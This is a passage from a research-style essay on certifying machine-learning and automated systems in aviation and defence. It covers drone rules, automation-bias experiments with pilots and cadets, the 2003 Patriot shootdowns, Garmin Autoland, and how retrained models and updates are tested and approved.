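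In exchange, the drones would have to detect and avoid other cooperating aircraft automatically. Manufacturers would declare that their designs meet industry standards that the FAA has accepted, instead of going through ordinary type certification. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a delivery company with only a permit could have up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each. Above that number it would need a certificate, with a safety management system and a training programme that the FAA accepts.

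The limit of 100 drones applies to the whole company. Nilsson's summary gives no fixed number per coordinator, only the principle that coordinators must not have more aircraft than they can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. Suppose a coordinator has 20 drones, and each needs three minutes of attention once in ten flight hours. That averages two events and six minutes of work an hour, and about one event in ten will arrive while the coordinator is still busy with another. If a sudden storm affects all 20 drones, an hour's work arrives at once. A sensible limit has to be based on the storm rather than the average hour. The FAA intends to judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

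The proposal also affects people who do not operate the drones. Ryan explains that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to the drones in some circumstances. The pilot of an old aeroplane with no transmitter would then have to spot a small drone in time, without training on the system or a display to help. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January.

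Industry groups objected to the controls. In a summary of the comments, DLA Piper (2025) reported complaints that coordinators would only be able to give high-level commands through the automation, which would remove human intervention as a last safeguard. The drone maker DJI argues in *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone* that the requirement for simplified interaction would exclude manually flown drones, which make up most drones in use today. DJI has a commercial interest because it sells such drones, but that doesn't invalidate the safety objection.

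### Military equipment and short courses

Armed forces often give new equipment to ordinary units after a brief course. For example, the British Army has bought SMASH, a rifle sight that helps infantry shoot down small drones. The soldier selects a target, and the software tracks it and can hold back the shot until it predicts a hit. The soldier is a professional with no machine-learning knowledge, and the sight now handles aiming ahead of a moving target, which used to take long practice.

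The light-sport rule sets out what a design must guarantee in return for a shorter course, but no general military rule seems to do the same. Directive 3000.09 requires training that teaches operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Each programme decides how long the training lasts. A soldier using the sight can see which object the software has locked on to, but a staff officer who uses a language model to summarise reports cannot see from the summary what it left out. Even so, in December 2025 the Pentagon opened commercial models to about three million people through its GenAI.mil platform and offered them free training.

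Short courses also lose their effect as trained soldiers leave. If a third of a unit leaves each year, 44% of those who attended the original course remain after two years (2/3 × 2/3), and 30% after three. Their replacements may learn from a colleague, who is likely to pass on the normal routine and forget the warnings. Programmes could repeat part of the operational test with soldiers who learned to use the equipment from a colleague.

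### Whether simpler operation is safer

The best argument for simpler operation is the accident record. Loss of control in flight is the leading cause of fatal accidents in US private flying, despite decades of training. A design that prevents it would help the pilots who fly least. For drones, the FAA argues instead that nobody is on board to take control, so the industry has come to rely on technology rather than human intervention (quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules part 108 explained*, 2025).

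The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the standard objection in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to deal with the failures that designers could not handle, while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A pilot needs similar skills to notice that a network has misplaced a runway.

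A pilot trained only on simplified controls never learns such skills. Whether that pilot is safer overall depends on how often the automation fails and how often the pilot copes. As an invented example, suppose conventional aircraft have five fatal losses of control per million flight hours and simplified controls reduce this to one. If the automation also has f failures per million hours that the pilot must handle, and a fraction q of these are fatal because the pilot does not cope, the new total is 1 + f × q fatal accidents per million hours. The simplified aircraft is safer if f × q is below 4.

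If there is one such failure per million hours, the simpler aircraft is safer even if the pilot never copes. At ten failures per million hours, it is safer only if the pilot copes with more than 60% of them. At a hundred, the pilot must cope with more than 96%, which is a lot to expect from someone with 20 hours of training. The case for a less skilled operator therefore depends mostly on evidence about the automation.

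In an aircraft with no primary flight controls, the pilot's remaining job is to decide when to stop or change the flight, so more hand-flying practice would not help. An instructor can teach those decisions in a simulator by introducing failures. The same applies to drone coordinators. A requirement for recent experience does little if it counts hours of uneventful supervision, because a coordinator could meet it for years without ever handling 20 drones in a storm.

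## Whether operators without specialist training perform safely: experiments and accidents

Training requirements assume that people who meet them will cope when the automation is wrong. A proper test would give the real system to its intended users, include rare errors they did not expect, and record how they responded. No published experiment on a machine-learning system in aviation or defence appears to do all of this. Researchers have tested students, members of the public and some professionals on simplified tasks, in most cases using scripted outputs in place of a real AI system.

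Most of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. Operators make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system gave no alert.

### Members of the public

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, the largest sample so far. The participants had no military training for the task. After five practice rounds with feedback, they were shown a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their answer.

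People with some background in AI relied on it most, changing their answers after its advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. A short general course on AI might therefore make a complete beginner rely on it more, but the experiment can't show this because it compared people who already differed in background and trained no one.

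Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right, so skill at the task seems to matter about as much as knowledge of AI. Few people were at the top of the AI scale, as only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

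### Cadets compared with the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets had military training and some teaching about AI, but no course on this aid.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and AI background.

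The adviser's level of testing also influenced the cadets more than the public. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases. An authority would want operators to respond as the cadets did, because a system's test record is the best information most operators will have about it.

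The researchers think military education may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets got 77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public. They were also volunteers, earned a little course credit, and took the test three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 45% of rounds, there would be about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the comparison. The comparison therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping an answer that the AI has confirmed is not rejection. If so, the 8% and 18% are probably too low, because some people had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it and so could not switch to it.

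### Experienced pilots

Job experience does not reliably protect people from over-relying on automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used a flight simulator to test professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the engine's other instruments looked normal. The more experienced pilots were also more likely to miss events that the automation failed to report.

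Some of the pilots later remembered seeing other signs of trouble that had not been there. Assessors who rely on interviews after a trial could therefore wrongly conclude that a pilot had checked the instruments. Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

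Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, compared 37 French student military pilots with 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators. In a task involving an attack near friendly troops, participants had five seconds to choose between two images of the supposed target, one from a human controller on the ground and one from an AI-equipped drone. Each source had a stated reliability between 20% and 90%.

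Both groups usually chose the more reliable source. When the two sources were equally reliable, the experienced crews chose the human 71% of the time and the students 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group favoured the AI, which is reassuring about their attitudes. The experiment doesn't show whether they would make errors, because it measured only which source people preferred, and the researchers had matched the images so that neither was more likely to be chosen. The experienced group was also 14 years older on average, so the effects of age and experience can't be separated.

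*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation bias in both individuals and teams. It concluded that neither expertise nor training prevents it. The cadets' results suggest that some groups are less prone to this bias, but the cadets still followed some wrong advice that they had enough information to reject.

### Warnings and practice with failures

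The simplest form of training is a warning that the system can be wrong. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows that such a warning can achieve little. Eighty students flew short simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

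Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.2 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy: they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were.

The aid still improved the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. But on the 12 events where it failed, the students who had it got fewer than six right. If those events are the ones that cause accidents, reporting only the overall score could make a less safe system look better.

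Practising with failures works better than a warning alone, but only for the type of failure practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that reported and diagnosed faults. All were warned that the aid might fail, and half also experienced two faults during training that the aid did not report. In the test that followed, the aid missed two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed another.

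| Failure in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First fault the aid did not report | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second fault the aid did not report | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

The first group learned almost as much from one real failure as the second had learned from practice, but in an aircraft that first failure might be fatal. The practice did not help at all with the wrong diagnosis. The same laboratory had found the reverse in an earlier experiment, where people who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for faults the aid had missed.

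A course on a runway display should therefore include both guidance that disappears and guidance that looks normal but is wrong. Even this may not be enough, because a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Bahner and colleagues tested only about a dozen people per group, so the percentages are rough, but the difference for the first missed fault is large.

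It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a reliable aid before it failed. They found that failures affected people's later behaviour more than correct advice did. This supports practice with failures, but a laboratory session can't show whether a pilot will still check the display after a year without an error.

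### Language-model assistants

Recent studies of language models have mostly measured pilots' opinions of them. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated answers to five tactical questions taken from a manual, and the average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.4 out of five. *LeRAAT* (2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator, gave it access to flight data, weather and aircraft manuals, and asked professional pilots about the model's recommendations. Neither evaluation shows what a pilot would do with a convincing wrong answer.

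*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) measured the errors of eight pilots as they worked through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. Only one of them flew Black Hawks. A language model used measurements of their brain activity, among other things, to decide how to present guidance and how much to give. Each pilot also did the task with randomly presented guidance and with only the paper checklist.

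The pilots made about a third fewer errors with the paper checklist than with the adaptive guidance, and were not significantly slower. The researchers suggest that the guidance may have made the pilots complacent. In interviews, several pilots praised the guidance. One complained that without it "I had to constantly check things myself". This constant checking may be why the pilots made fewer errors with the paper checklist.

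Eight pilots are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experiment did not include deliberately wrong guidance. The models in the Brazilian and Black Hawk studies are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but people might be worse at catching them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

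### How strong the experiments are

The grades below apply to the evidence about whether an operator would use a real system safely, not to the quality of the researchers' work.

| Experiment | Operators it most resembles | Errors in the aid | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Laypeople | Half of the advice | Weak: most participants could barely do the task |
| Kahn and colleagues | Future officers with no course on the system | Half of the advice | Moderate: errors measured, but several differences between the groups |
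| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots trained on similar automation | A few planted errors | Fairly strong: suitable users and a realistic task, but older automation |
| Marchand and colleagues | Military aircrew with no course on the system | No correct answer to compare with | Weak: preferences only |
| Skitka | Laypeople with brief practice | 12 of 100 events | Moderate: good comparison, simple task |
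| Bahner and colleagues | Laypeople with several hours of training | 3 of 14 faults | Moderate: clear effect, few people |
| *AdaptiveCoPilot* | Pilots mostly new to the aircraft | None planted | Weak: eight people |

The strongest evidence is also the least encouraging, since it comes from professional pilots who knew their equipment.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. It destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Its software was conventional, with classification rules written by engineers. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

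The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad, and the aircraft's flight path met them. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

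The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but on generic threats rather than the ones they were likely to meet in Iraq. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, so more training of that kind might have made the mistake more likely.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about Patriot in general. The system was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, and said this would require changes to the software, displays and training.

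Given those numbers, even a very accurate classifier can be dangerous. If a hypothetical system recognised all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about 13 missiles, of which four would be friendly aircraft. An operator who heard that the system was "99.99% accurate" would probably not expect nearly a third of its missile reports to be wrong. The same applies to a neural network, and an applicant should give operators the error rate for each type of alert under the conditions they will face.

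Investigators could at least read Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, which they could not do with a trained network.

Teaching crews to distrust automation would not solve the problem either. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

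### Emergency automatic landing

Garmin's Autoland is for a passenger who cannot fly. If the pilot collapses, the passenger presses one button. The system chooses an airport using information such as weather, fuel and runway length, flies there, sends updates on its actions to air traffic control, lands and stops. It can also activate automatically, and a pilot who has recovered can switch it off.

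The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, as part of a particular aircraft type and for emergencies only. Each additional type needs its own approval. Garmin's detailed compliance evidence is not public. The approval is a precedent for letting a layperson start a flight function whose failure could kill everyone on board, but not for certifying a neural network, because Autoland uses conventional automation.

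Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The owner had added the system to the 1984 aircraft in February, according to King Air Magazine. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported that, according to the FAA, the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and the system activated. It landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

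Early reports suggested that the crew had been incapacitated, but the operator denied this, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). There were two pilots and no passengers on board. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The flight showed that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but not that a frightened passenger would find and press the button. One success is also very weak statistical evidence of reliability, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%.

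There are better reasons to expect the design to suit laypeople. The passenger mainly has to decide whether the pilot can still fly, which is usually obvious, and doesn't have to judge whether the chosen airport or glide path is right. If the passenger presses the button unnecessarily, the aircraft makes an unplanned landing, which a healthy pilot can cancel.

The acceptable failure rate depends on what would happen without the system. If nine in ten passengers would crash without help, a system that failed once in 100 uses would save most of them, but the same failure rate would be intolerable in a system that landed every flight. Autoland's approval for emergencies therefore does not support using it routinely. The applicant still has to show that it will not switch itself on at a dangerous moment.

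### Why the results differ

Operators rely more on the system when they are short of time, but more time alone is not enough for them to catch its errors. The Patriot crew had a minute, and participants in the target experiments had only seconds. The students running the life-support simulation had time to check the readings, yet most still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Operators also need evidence that clearly contradicts the error and a reason to look for it.

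The visibility of the error seems to matter more. A passenger can see that the pilot is unconscious, but a Patriot operator could not see that the system had misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile. Designers can sometimes make hidden errors visible, for instance by listing the reports that a language model left out of its summary.

A safe default protects people who are unsure. A pilot who doubts a runway display can usually abandon the landing and try again. For a Patriot crew, waiting might have meant being hit by a real missile, so neither firing nor waiting was safe. Where there is no safe default, an applicant needs much stronger evidence about both the system and its operators.

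Rare failures cause fewer dangerous situations, but they give operators less reason to check. These experiments, like usability trials with frequent planted errors, may therefore overestimate how many people would notice a failure in service.

### Studies that nobody appears to have done

No published trial seems to have tested how private pilots respond to a machine-learned runway display that gives a believable but wrong glide path, how unbriefed passengers respond to a realistic pilot collapse with Autoland on board, or how staff officers respond to language-model summaries that omit a vital report. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) examines how controllers trust one another, their organisation and their current tools, in preparation for AI agents, but does not test how they respond to an agent's mistakes.

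The most useful missing study would compare operators with and without a course on the same system, after months of normal use. If the course reduced the share of pilots who follow a wrong output from 18% to 8%, the same difference as between the public and the cadets, the study would need about 170 pilots in each group, each facing one unexpected error. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level. Marchand and colleagues had 37 participants, one of the larger professional samples.

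## Changes to the system after approval

An approval covers the version of a system that the authority examined, used under the conditions the applicant declared. Those conditions can change even if the model is frozen, for example when airports repaint runways, airlines open new routes or mechanics fit replacement cameras. The applicant therefore has to keep checking that its original evidence still applies, and it needs new evidence whenever it replaces the model.

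### Why the model stays frozen

Freezing the model after approval keeps it identical across the fleet. If engineers find a fault in one aircraft's model, they know that every other aircraft has it and that one correction will fix them all. If 100 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 100 different models, and the original test results would not accurately describe any of them.

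The FAA warns that a system that learns in service could learn something inaccurate, or something that is true in only one place. Suppose a runway detector adjusts itself after each landing, and its aircraft spends two months flying to an airport where construction has moved the start of the landing area. The detector may then do worse at other airports.

For a model that keeps learning in service, the applicant would have to show that no likely series of flights could bring its performance below the approved limits. The applicant might limit how far the parameters can change, test the model on a fixed set of images after every adjustment, and restore the last good version if the model fails. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have accepted such measures. EASA told Halldale that new versions should be introduced through controlled, documented changes instead. The drawback is that a model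 that is fixed between versions repeats a known error until the next version is ready.

### Recording what the system and its users do

EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, made every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper binding. In Issue 2, EASA distinguishes three purposes for recording, and wants it to start no later than the system does and continue until the system stops.

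| Purpose | Who uses the data | What they look for | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring by the operator | The airline or other organisation using the system | Whether crews use it safely and precautions work | Not required |
| Continuing assessment by the applicant | The organisation that obtained the approval | Unexpected behaviour, and drift from the conditions assumed at approval | Not required |
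| Accident investigation | Official safety investigators | The order of inputs, outputs and user actions before the accident | Required on aircraft |

One recorder can serve several purposes. For an investigation, it may also need to capture voices, or images of the user's workstation, to show where communication between the user and the system broke down.

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making 1,500 landings a year, would produce 90 million images from the final minutes of its approaches alone. An applicant might keep full video only around detected errors, but it should also keep a random sample of ordinary approaches to look for errors that nobody detected at the time.

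A private aircraft with a landing aid usually has no airline to do the operator's monitoring. A private pilot who has taken no course on the system can't do it either, so the applicant needs another way to collect the data. The European Cockpit Association's proposed limit on the use of pilots' data also does not settle whether a retrained version still counts as the system originally certified.

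### Detecting drift across a fleet

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because an airline schedules more night flights. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes. If airlines adopt slower climbs to save fuel, a model that predicts climb rates for air traffic control will be wrong even when its inputs resemble its training data. Checking the inputs would not reveal this, so the applicant also has to compare predictions with what the aircraft did.

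EASA wants the applicant to set the measures, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For aircraft, it suggests treating the check like a certification maintenance requirement, a scheduled task on which the safety analysis depends. Mechanics already inspect some backup parts this way because they can fail unnoticed, and a model can likewise become unsuited to its surroundings without setting off a warning.

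Suppose the applicant assumed that 10% of landings would be at night, but the share rises to 12%. A single aircraft would make about 15 night landings a month instead of 12 or 13, which is well within normal variation. The fleet of 100 would make 1,500 instead of 1,250, a difference of more than seven standard deviations if the landings are independent.

Changes in the rate of rare failures are much harder to detect. If the detector fails dangerously on one landing in 100,000, this fleet will have 1.5 such failures a year on average. If the rate doubles, the average will rise to three, but three or more failures would occur in about 19% of years even at the original rate. The applicant should therefore also track something that can be measured more often, such as the average difference between the detector's position estimate and the aircraft's satellite position.

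*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that service data can strengthen or invalidate that claim. For example, an increase in night flights would reopen only the claims that depend on the share of night flights. The paper acknowledges that the rules for doing this still have to be developed. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) also finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators.

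### Reporting problems and restricting use

Under European airworthiness rules, the holder of an approval must collect and investigate reports of failures, and must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it. If EASA finds the condition unsafe, it decides what must be done and by when, and issues an airworthiness directive, a mandatory instruction to operators. The American rule gives manufacturers 24 hours to report certain failures.

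These reporting rules suit a cracked bracket better than a neural network, which is expected to make occasional errors. One failure to detect a runway may be within the approved error rate, but 20 at the same airport suggest a fault. The applicant has to decide in advance which errors or patterns of errors to report. It can't rely on pilots alone to identify them, because a pilot who loses the guidance and lands by eye may not think the event is worth reporting.

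Within days, a directive can prohibit use at night, long before a retrained model is ready. A restriction may be necessary even when neither the model nor its surroundings have changed. EASA warns that protection against attack may weaken faster for machine learning than for ordinary aviation technology, because researchers are still finding new attacks and no defence works in every case.

### Retraining a runway detector

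Suppose a manufacturer has approval for a runway detector that works by day and at night, and airlines report poor results at several desert airports. The original training set has 30,000 images, including 3,000 taken at night. The manufacturer adds 45,000 daytime images from those airports, which reduces the share of night images from 10% to 4%.

A network trained further on only the new images might lose abilities it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on the complete data set reduces this, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026). The team therefore uses all 75,000 images. But night images now count for less in the average error that training tries to minimise, so the network can still get worse at night.

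The new images need the same checks as the old ones. An attacker who can alter the images collected from the fleet may be able to change how the next model behaves. EASA calls this poisoning and wants applicants to protect the integrity of the data they collect.

The team then has to decide how much of the original evidence it can keep.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Coverage and labels of the data | Check the new images and the combined set |
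| Accuracy and robustness | Repeat, with separate results for each important condition |
| Mathematical proofs | Repeat, because the old proofs cover only the old weights |
| Conversion to flight hardware | Repeat the comparison between the trained and installed models |
| Runtime monitor | Test it against the new model's errors |
| Program that runs the network | Keep, if the program and hardware are unchanged |
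| Trials with pilots | Repeat if errors look different or occur in new conditions |

The team tests both versions on 10,000 independent approaches that it did not use in training.

| Test approaches | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 by day | 90 (1.0%) | 54 (0.6%) |
| 1,000 at night | 20 (2.0%) | 40 (4.0%) |
| All 10,000 | 110 (1.10%) | 94 (0.94%) |

Average accuracy rises from 98.90% to 99.06%, but the error rate at night doubles. The average improves only because nine in ten approaches are during the day. If more than one in six were at night, the new version would be worse overall. For a cargo airline that flies 60% of its approaches at night, the error rate would rise from 1.6% to 2.6%.

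Engineers can find this kind of regression by comparing the two versions case by case. Suppose the new version makes 28 errors at night that the old one did not, and corrects 8 of the old one's errors. If the two versions were equally good at night, a result this bad for the new one would occur by chance about 0.06% of the time. The team can also examine the 28 images to look for the cause.

The new version passes if the only requirement is an average error below 1.2%, but fails if there is also a limit of 3% at night. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, makes the general point that a better average score is not enough reason to deploy an update. The team could add night images and train again, or restrict the new version to daylight. It could also keep the old model for night landings, but would then have to show that the system switches safely between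 the two models at dusk.

### When a retrained model is a major change

In both Europe and the United States, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Any other change is major. An approved European design organisation can classify changes itself and approve the minor ones without sending them to EASA.

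Doubling the error rate at night appreciably affects the detector's reliability, so the change should be classified as major. But a literal reading of EASA's guidance on conventional software could let a manufacturer classify it as minor, especially if the manufacturer looked only at the average error rate. At level C, currently the limit for learned parts, the guidance treats a code change as major mainly when it is deep, such as re-engineering the program for a new processor. Retraining can alter every weight in a network without changing any code. It would be safer to base the classification on changes in behaviour under each important condition.

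### What operators need to know about an update

In 2019 Bansal and colleagues found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still worsen the results people get with it. The people had learned when to rely on the AI's recommendations, and the update caused errors in new cases. The participants were laypeople doing a simple task, but pilots also learn from experience when their equipment is reliable.

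A bulletin announcing "improved accuracy" would therefore mislead pilots about this detector. They need to know that it now makes twice as many errors at night, and they may need to practise recognising those errors. If the manufacturer updates the fleet gradually, a private pilot with no training on the system might rent an aircraft with the old version on Monday and one with the new version on Friday. The manufacturer can't expect that pilot to remember which version each aircraft has, so a version that needs different handling should probably not enter service in this form.

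### Military updates in days or weeks

An enemy can change its camouflage or jamming within days, and an old target recogniser may then be more dangerous than a hastily tested new one. Restricting the old recogniser's use, which is the usual response in civil aviation, may leave soldiers without protection. Commercial language models also change quickly. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Collins and the FAA needed more than a year to agree on the evidence for one small advisory network, although later versions should take less time.

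Directive 3000.09 requires regression tests, preferably automated, when software changes after initial operational testing, to show that critical safety features have not got worse. A computer can run a new recogniser on 3,000 stored images of civilian vehicles in minutes. If the recogniser makes no errors and the images are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for such images is 0.1%. But the stored images may not include new camouflage, and collecting and labelling new images takes longer than running the test.

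Frequent updates also prevent a version from building up a long service record. The fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 5,800 hours a week. If the model changes weekly, a week without failures supports a claimed failure rate no lower than about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, whereas a year without failures on one version would support 10⁻⁵. Engineers could combine data from different weeks only if they could show that the versions were similar enough. Rapid updates are easier to defend when fixed limits and trusted backups provide most of the safety, as on the X-62A.

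One compromise is to run the new version in the background while people keep using the old one. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's proposed Issue 3 allows such "shadow operations" as a source of service data. Shadow operations can show how often the two versions disagree, but not how users would respond to the new one.

### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical regulators can approve some updates before they are developed. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration explicit authority to accept predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If a later update follows the plan, the manufacturer does not need to apply again. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider specified at the first assessment.

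*Update Opacity* (2026) generalises the idea by defining an envelope of foreseen changes within which a system still meets preset conditions, as measured by documented methods. For the runway detector, a plan might allow new training images from more airports, but not a different camera or a wider operational design domain. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have adopted such plans for aircraft. The FAA does want assurance methods for revisions to be proportionate, because the work of assuring each version limits how often a company can update.

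Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that medical regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment and less on planning for future changes to algorithms. A plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. But monitoring alone is a poor substitute in aviation, because a rise in rare failures may take years to detect across a fleet.

Permitted changes can also add up. If a plan lets the error rate at night rise by up to 10% with each update, eight updates could more than double it, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. The plan should therefore require each version to be compared with the one the authority originally approved, as well as with its predecessor. Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe version will pass. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5% of the time, and a company submits 14 unsafe versions, there is about an even chance that at least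 one will pass. The authority therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley has raised a different objection, that users may not understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. A plan agreed between a manufacturer and an authority addresses this only if it also covers what users must learn. For the runway detector, the plan could require a new trial with pilots whenever an update causes errors to occur in different conditions, even if average performance improves.
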